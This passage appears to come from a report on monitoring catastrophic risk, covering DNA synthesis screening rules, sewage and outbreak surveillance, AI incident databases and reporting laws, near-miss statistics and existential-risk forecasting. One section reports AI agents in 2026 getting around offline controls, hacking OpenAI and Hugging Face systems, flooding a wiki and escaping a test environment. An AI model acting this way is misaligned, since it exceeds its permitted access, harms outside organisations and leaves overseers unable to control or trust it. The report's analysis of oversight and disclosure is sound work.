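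If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those passed the test, 72 per cent of companies would catch a dangerous order. But a malicious buyer would not choose a company at random, so the other 28 per cent would matter more than the average suggests. Monrad and colleagues also include a goal of strategic ambiguity, meaning that disclosures should leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which providers might let an order through. This makes screening an awkward indicator, because the public can see the overall percentage but not the names needed to verify it.

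Synthetic DNA is only one way to obtain dangerous material. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that American border officers can seize a suspicious biological sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Its examples include unlicensed laboratories found by accident. Any count of what screening misses should include these cases, though nobody knows how many similar ones remain undiscovered.

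### The American rules and S.3741

The United States introduced screening rules in April 2024, when the White House science office required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed them. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-emergency agency ASPR, records that an executive order of 5 May 2025 told departments to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. For the year and a half between the order and the replacement, suppliers and laboratories knew that the rules would change but not how.

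NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as much stronger than the old one. Suppliers to federally funded scientists will have to use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers, whereas the old framework relied on a patchwork of self-declarations. Benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

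The reporting rules may be the most valuable part for people who track the risk. If suppliers and software companies report flagged orders to federal authorities in a standard way, officials will be able to count those orders over time across the whole federally funded market. A rise in the count could mean more suspicious buyers, better software or a longer list of dangerous sequences, so NIST would have to record changes to its list and software alongside the counts.

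The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. More importantly, the policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than competitors that do.

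U.S. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) would close this gap by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. According to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, the bill would create a federal list of dangerous sequences, subject providers to audits and allow civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. It would also support ways for providers to compare orders without exposing customers' data.

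The bill has unusually broad support. In June, scholars at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial motive as well as a public one, since a law would impose the same costs on competitors that skip the checks. AI companies would gain another safeguard that does not depend on their own models refusing to help.

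Even so, neither chamber had passed a bill by mid-November. S.3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aims for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not enacted by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

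Foreign suppliers would have to follow American rules to sell to American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests this could spread screening abroad without a treaty, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The rules would have little effect on suppliers that never sell to Americans.

### Reports of unusual illness

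If a dangerous pathogen gets past these checks, or emerges naturally, monitors have to find it in people. Most public-health surveillance counts laboratory-confirmed cases of known diseases. This gives reliable trends but can miss a new disease, which has no test and no category on the reporting form. In event-based surveillance, which is meant to catch such diseases, analysts and software search news reports, social media, doctors' messages and rumours for clusters of unusual illness, then ask local health authorities to investigate. Under the International Health Regulations, countries have to assess such events within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that one may be an international emergency.

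The discovery of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) shows that outbreak monitoring can work well but slowly. In June 2012 a man died of pneumonia in a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and a virologist there found an unknown coronavirus in his samples. In September, about three months after the man's death, the virologist described the virus on ProMED, an email list for outbreak reports. That message soon led doctors in London to recognise the same virus in another patient.

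Detecting outbreaks through doctors' reports depends on people becoming ill in a way that a doctor finds strange. A virus that causes ordinary symptoms, or severe illness only years later, can spread widely before anyone looks for it. HIV had been spreading for decades when American doctors first described AIDS in 1981. A hospital worried about its reputation or a government worried about trade can also suppress reports. Software that scans local news in many languages makes suppression harder, but it produces many false alarms, and someone still has to visit the hospital to check them.

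### Sequencing sewage

Infected people shed genetic material from many pathogens into sewage, whether or not they feel ill. Health agencies already track known viruses in sewage with tests that each look for one target. These tests are cheap and sensitive, but they detect only pathogens chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect pathogens nobody was looking for.

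The difficulty is that almost everything in sewage is harmless. A sequencing machine reads short fragments, called reads, and very few of them come from any one human virus. The expected number is

expected pathogen reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of the genetic material

If a pathogen accounts for one in 100 million reads, a laboratory that sequences a billion reads should expect ten from the pathogen, though chance usually puts the number between about 4 and 17. If each read covers 150 letters of genetic code, ten reads cover at most 1,500 letters, about 5 per cent of a coronavirus genome. That may be enough to recognise a relative of a known virus, but it is seldom enough to tell how the two differ. To find a wholly unfamiliar pathogen, analysts can look for sequences whose share grows steadily from one sample to the next, but collecting enough samples takes time.

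The number of people infected before detection depends on what share of reads the virus makes up at a given level of infection. That share varies enormously, because some viruses are shed heavily into sewage and others barely at all, and because laboratories prepare samples differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a virus is spreading through a city of a million people and infections double every five days. It makes up one in 100 million reads when 1 per cent of residents have caught it in the past week, and an alert requires ten reads. With a billion reads, the alert comes from a sample taken when about 16,000 people have been infected in total. If transport, sequencing and analysis take another week, about 42,000 have been infected by the time the alert is raised.

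Doctors in the same city might raise the alarm after seeing five severe cases, plus a week for checks. The table compares the two methods for viruses that differ only in how often and how soon they cause severe illness.

| Virus | Infected when doctors' reports are confirmed | Infected when sewage results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 severely ill, two weeks after infection | About 4,600 | About 42,000 |
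| 1 in 1,000 severely ill, two weeks after infection | About 92,000 | About 42,000 |
| 1 in 50 severely ill, ten weeks after infection | Most of the city | About 42,000 |

On these assumptions, if a virus quickly makes many people very ill, doctors detect it more than two weeks before the sequencing laboratory does. Sequencing is more useful for a virus that spreads unnoticed, which is also the kind that could reach the most people before anyone responded. Ten times as many reads would allow detection at a tenth of the infections, about 17 days earlier in this example, but a second tenfold increase would gain only another 17 days and cost ten times as much again. Halving the week between sampling and result would gain three and a half days regardless of the number of reads, and may be cheaper. Some programmes also sample aircraft sewage or swabs from arriving travellers, which can reveal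 an outbreak in a country that does little testing of its own.

### Funding in late 2026

Most of these systems depend on public money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States built a national wastewater testing network, mostly for targeted tests of known viruses. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting the network's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Such a cut would be easy to defend in a year without a major outbreak, when monitoring has little to show. It would also be hard to reverse, because recognising an unusual reading requires a long record of ordinary ones. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026, which weakens its connection to the body that verifies many reports of unusual illness.

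Teran found that cuts to American academic funding had left some laboratories able to continue existing work but not start new projects. In January 2026 RAND and Helena, a non-profit organisation, brought together 22 people from AI companies, biotechnology, biosecurity and universities to discuss responses to AI-enabled biological attacks. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, a newsletter on AI in the life sciences, reports that the group considering responses to an attack on American wheat favoured broader biosurveillance and screening DNA orders for agricultural pathogens, which gets less attention than screening for human ones. Participants concluded that political backing matters as much as technical feasibility. In the newsletter's view, almost none of the proposed measures has sustained funding or political will.

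### How much warning each point gives

No one has watched an AI-assisted biological attack develop from start to finish, so any comparison of lead times is an estimate.

| Where monitors look | Likely warning | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Months or years before misuse | Who intends harm, and tools that companies keep private |
| DNA orders | Days to months before a pathogen exists | Natural outbreaks, and suppliers that do not screen |
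| Unusual illness | None before the first infections | Mild, slow or concealed disease |
| Sewage | None before the first infections | Pathogens that people shed very little, and places without sampling |

Earlier warnings are less specific. A red rating applies to everyone who might use a tool, nearly all of whom are legitimate scientists, while a suspicious order points to a particular customer and a confirmed cluster of illness to a particular place. This is a reason to fund all of these methods. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that takes a similarly broad approach. The report's nine measures range from protecting biological tools and datasets to detection, and it presents public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker gains less from an outbreak that officials can contain quickly.

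The methods also differ in how much people must do after a warning. A supplier that finds a dangerous order can refuse to fill it. A tool's red rating has no effect until a developer or government restricts access, and by then people may have copied the tool. When an unfamiliar sequence appears in sewage, officials must decide from a few reads whether to test more people, warn hospitals or wait a week for the next sample. In the example above, infections would grow more than two and a half times during that week.

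## Recording incidents and near misses

An incident record describes what went wrong in a single event, when it happened, which system or pathogen it involved, who was harmed, who noticed and what they did afterwards. Investigators in aviation and nuclear power also record near misses. Analysts of catastrophic risk depend on them even more, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data.

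### What goes into a record

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of event count, whether harm must have occurred or only been possible, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

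People tend to report only the legal minimum if a regulator can punish them for what they report. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and other staff. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, but warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

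A record also needs enough detail for someone to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses the tools an agent can use, the reasoning text it writes as it works, and how its developer trained it. In one example, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. A news report can describe the broken computer, but an investigator needs the agent's logs to learn which change broke it, and usually only the developer or the user has them.

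### Collections built from public reports

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects news reports that members of the public submit. Editors group all reports of one event under a single number, so fifty articles about one crash count as one incident. By mid-2026 the database held more than 1,300 incidents.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect news articles, group them by event and label each event as an incident if harm has occurred or a hazard if harm is plausible. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a typical entry. It lists the people affected, the types of harm, the severity and an AI-written explanation of the label. The event it records is a warning from OpenAI about future models, and no attack had taken place. Another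 entry from the same month, OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), records a company's acknowledgement of a known weakness. An analyst counting near misses would have to remove entries like these.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that the monitor's records rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace the 2026 total would be about 6,900. They warn that the totals also depend on news coverage and on changes in how the monitor collects articles. Total AI use is also unknown. If it doubled from 2024 to 2025, the 70 per cent rise in records would mean fewer recorded incidents per use.

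METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a narrower collection. METR had an AI agent search public documents and kept every incident described in enough detail. Of the 24 it found, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, and the other three came from one OpenAI blog post. Companies gave METR two more anonymously. Using this list to compare developers would make the company that published the most appear to have the worst models.

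### Legal duties to report

Incident collections based on press reports miss whatever companies don't disclose, which is the main argument for compulsory reporting. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI and others have signed sets the deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of frontier models. The European deadlines below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and the Californian ones come from National Law Review and CounselStack, a legal database.

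| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days after becoming aware |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 15 days after becoming aware |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
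| SB 53 | A critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

According to National Law Review, the term "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A California Assembly analysis puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most near misses would therefore count only if they involved deception.

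These duties had given outsiders almost nothing to analyse by late 2026. European reports are not public, and there is no obvious public count of them. Developers and members of the public can file Californian reports confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state does not have to publish its anonymised annual summaries until 2027, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company. Outsiders have even less to analyse elsewhere. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

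### When agents left their tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on a hacking benchmark. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests.

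Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face reported the attack first even though OpenAI had the fullest logs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

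Other cases became public more slowly. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In the first week of September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how AI agents had filled a German software wiki with about 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the story, and Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks.

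Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The company said it had traditionally handled misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with a model's instructions or intended goals) as a research question for publications. The Next Web points out that the wiki episode does not fit neatly into any category in the European code either, because it caused no security breach and no measurable harm. A near miss like this can therefore go unreported without anyone clearly breaking a rule.

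| Event | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 9 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 days after the activity ended |
| Anthropic's models reach three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| Agents fill a German wiki, earlier in 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Weeks after OpenAI staff knew |
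| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it, October 2025 | OpenAI, 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| An agent leaves its test environment during training, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI, by 25 September | 5 days at most |

The fourth case was one of six that OpenAI published with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates it to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists what appears to be the same case as discovered on 25 May 2026. If it is the same case, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it. The shortest gap between discovery and publication among the six was 38 days.

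Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. The targets therefore do not cover the events outsiders would most want to hear about quickly.

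On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. If these figures are right, the public record held about a third of the cases. No court has tested the claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and still complained of unanswered questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

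California also cites incidents involving Australian government websites, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that agents accessed foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. One of the Australian systems was reportedly a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Neither the European code nor SB 53 clearly requires a California developer to tell the Australian government about such an incident unless someone is in imminent danger.

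Investigators can also disagree about a well-documented event. Hugging Face's team thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, while METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of control" because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and the means to carry it out, and she blamed a badly designed reward. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish OpenAI's case, in which models got around controls, from Anthropic's, in which staff had misconfigured the test environment. The distinction affects what to fix, because better configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but may not stop a model that actively looks for a way out.

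An incident can continue after it is detected. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A record with only the dates of the event and its disclosure would not show that delay.

### Accidents in biological laboratories

Biology has had compulsory reporting for longer. American laboratories that hold listed dangerous pathogens must immediately notify the Federal Select Agent Program of any theft, loss or release, and file a form within seven days. They have reported about 200 possible releases in a typical year, nearly all small exposures that infected nobody. Laboratories that work only with unlisted pathogens and receive no federal money can be outside this system.

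Laboratories cannot report accidents they have not noticed. *Laboratory-associated infections* (Pike, 1976) covers 3,921 cases, of which fewer than one in five followed a known accident. The rest were discovered only because someone fell ill. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2024) counted 309 infections and 16 escapes in published sources. About 14 infections a year worldwide is implausibly few. Laboratories have little reason to publish their accidents, and many countries do not require them to report any.

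News of an accident can also take a long time to reach senior officials or the public. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild bird-flu sample with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another federal laboratory. The recipients noticed in May, but the agency's leaders did not find out until about six weeks later. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

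These failures resemble those in AI, where a recipient also noticed the Hugging Face breach and some OpenAI staff knew about the wiki before the public did. Canada publishes its count of biological laboratory exposures with the number of licensed laboratories, so readers can calculate a rate. AI developers could do the same now by publishing the number of agent runs with the number of incidents.

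Analysts can sometimes estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent lists. Suppose one group finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first group found a third of the second group's incidents, so it probably found about a third of all incidents, which makes the total about 60. In practice, both groups are likely to find the same newsworthy cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

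### From small events to large ones

Analysts often start from the absence of a catastrophe. If the chance of one is p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

When no catastrophe has occurred in n trials, statisticians use about 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of one per trial, because any higher chance would leave less than a 5 per cent probability of seeing none. If 10,000 test runs of AI agents have passed without a catastrophe, the bound is 0.03 per cent per run. For a developer that carries out a million runs a year, this bound still allows up to 300 catastrophes a year. Showing in this way that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 per cent a year would take about 300 years without one.

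Near misses provide more information because they happen more often. Suppose that a field has three near misses in two years and that each had a 1 per cent chance of escalating into a catastrophe. Then

annual chance ≈ (3 / 2) × 0.01 = 1.5 per cent

Three is a small count, and a true rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.4 near misses a year could produce it by chance, which puts the annual risk between 0.3 and 4.4 per cent. The escalation figure is much less certain. If it could be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the annual risk ranges from 0.15 to 15 per cent. The near misses hardly narrow this down, because three events that did not escalate show only that the chance of escalation is probably below 63 per cent.

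Nuclear regulators can better estimate how likely an incident was to escalate because they have engineering models of their reactors. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has calculated how likely each serious fault was to lead to damage to the reactor core, given the safety systems that still worked. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and the commission estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's escape, or a laboratory infection, could grow into a global catastrophe.

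Correcting for missing reports raises the estimate. If the record holds only a third of near misses, as California's figures suggest for OpenAI, the count rises from three to nine and the estimate from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. This correction is probably too large, because companies are less likely to overlook or conceal the events that came closest to disaster, so the missing ones would have had a lower chance of escalating.

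The assumption of independence is harder to fix. Ten thousand runs of one model in one test environment share the same flaws, so they are closer to a single trial than to 10,000. If those runs covered 20 different combinations of model and environment, a more realistic bound would be about 14 per cent per combination. In the Hugging Face breach, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the same attack, which shows how strong the dependence can be.

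A near-miss rate for 2025 is also a poor forecast of later years, because developers have since replaced that year's models with more capable ones and changed their safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company used these failures to write new tests and add monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a good reason to record near misses even when nobody can estimate a probability from them.

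The largest events may develop differently from small ones. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, claimed in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, although the site had a low rate of ordinary injuries. That rate reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which had little to do with the state of the refinery's valves and alarms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies to AI a related theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, that in complex, tightly connected systems several minor failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to be working.

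For this reason, the thousands of deepfake frauds in the OECD's monitor are probably a poor guide to the risk of losing control of an AI system, however fast their number grows. The Hugging Face breach is a better guide because agents got past several safeguards one after another, as they would have to in a much larger disaster.

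## Forecasting rare catastrophes

When there is no engineering model of how a near miss could grow into a catastrophe, forecasters have to estimate the probability by judgement. They look for comparable past events, work out how often those led to the outcome in question, and adjust for what is different now. They attach a date to the probability so that others can check it later, but for the worst events that check is nearly impossible.

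### Eliciting, combining and scoring

Elicitation, the process of getting a probability from someone, starts with a question precise enough for two strangers to agree on whether the event happened. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and runs tournaments. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says his team spent about six months on definitions for a single tournament and wrote three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

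The wording of a question affects forecasts most when the event is rare. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 per cent. FRI then showed the same people a list of events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Some of the drop was imitation, because in a follow-up with a shorter list several people chose the lowest number on it. As of 2024 the team had not tried the list on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities and should be harder to sway, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still cut their estimates 600-fold.

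Tournament organisers combine the forecasts after participants have given their numbers and, usually, revised them in light of one another's reasons. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 20 per cent. The median is 0.5 per cent and the mean is 4.5 per cent, mostly because of the 20 per cent forecast. Organisers usually report medians, which is sensible if the 20 per cent was a careless answer. But a planner who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

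The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 10 per cent to look decisive.

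### The 2022 tournament

Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare how experts and proven forecasters judged the same catastrophes. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, so even the Black Death might not qualify, because its deaths were spread over a longer period. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results.

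Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. They then read another team's arguments and gave a final estimate. The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose teammates found their reasoning most useful.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |
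| Extinction from any cause | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07 per cent | 0.55 per cent |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Someone who worries about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens may have a general view of how fragile civilisation is, which evidence about any one technology will not change much.

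Months of debate did little to resolve the disagreement. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent over the tournament, and the median AI expert's fell from 6 to 3 per cent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, down from twelve times. Karger put little weight even on this narrowing, because participants had influenced one another and the news may have moved them. Dropout may also have contributed. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and if the most worried experts left first, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind.

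Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when events are unlikely to embarrass them.

The tournament's format may be partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise in the part of the tournament he saw. Karger recalls an expert citing the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

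Neither group was a fair sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats these risks as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, which probably raised the experts' risk estimates. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, which would have lowered them. Three superforecasters told him they had declined to take part because they thought the risks were not serious.

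### Why nobody can score the long-range answers

Suppose that 2100 arrives and AI has not caused extinction. The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.000016, and the experts' 3 per cent gets 0.0009. Both are almost perfect. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each forecast made the actual outcome, separates them no better:

0.996 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would now give the superforecasters a 50.7 per cent chance of being right. The AI catastrophe question is only slightly more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.11. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour would take about 113 independent questions like the extinction one, with the event not happening in any of them.

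For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk. The researchers tried two substitutes for the missing score.

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting what other participants will say. It is meant to encourage accuracy, since the best way to predict a well-informed group that is trying to be right is to try to be right oneself. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, and Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are correct, because people with unusual views probably find it harder to guess what the majority thinks, even when those views are right.

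The other substitute was accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tested this in 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individually, however, they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no clear evidence that the median beat trend extrapolation.

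Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The two groups did not underestimate progress in every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

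The institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of any long-term risk, so the superforecasters' low short-range forecasts are little evidence that their estimates of AI risk are also too low. Even when the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose only to 1 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after such systems arrive, and the resolved questions provide almost no evidence on that.

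### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the annual chance that people will cause an epidemic, on purpose or by accident, that kills more than 100,000 people, and how much AI adds to that chance. The target year was 2028.

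| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No stated change | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4 per cent |

By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They included closed model weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The result is useful to a government choosing measures because it estimates their effect, but it rests entirely on judgement, since nobody had tried the full combination.

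Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the experts' estimate should now be 1.5 per cent.

A later survey suggests that people did not draw that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier baseline. The later survey used a slightly wider definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate. The two surveys questioned different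 people, which may explain part of the difference. People may also expect a milestone to mean a great deal while it seems distant, then decide when a model passes it that the test was easier than they had thought.

The middle half of those 77 answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range that the median conceals.

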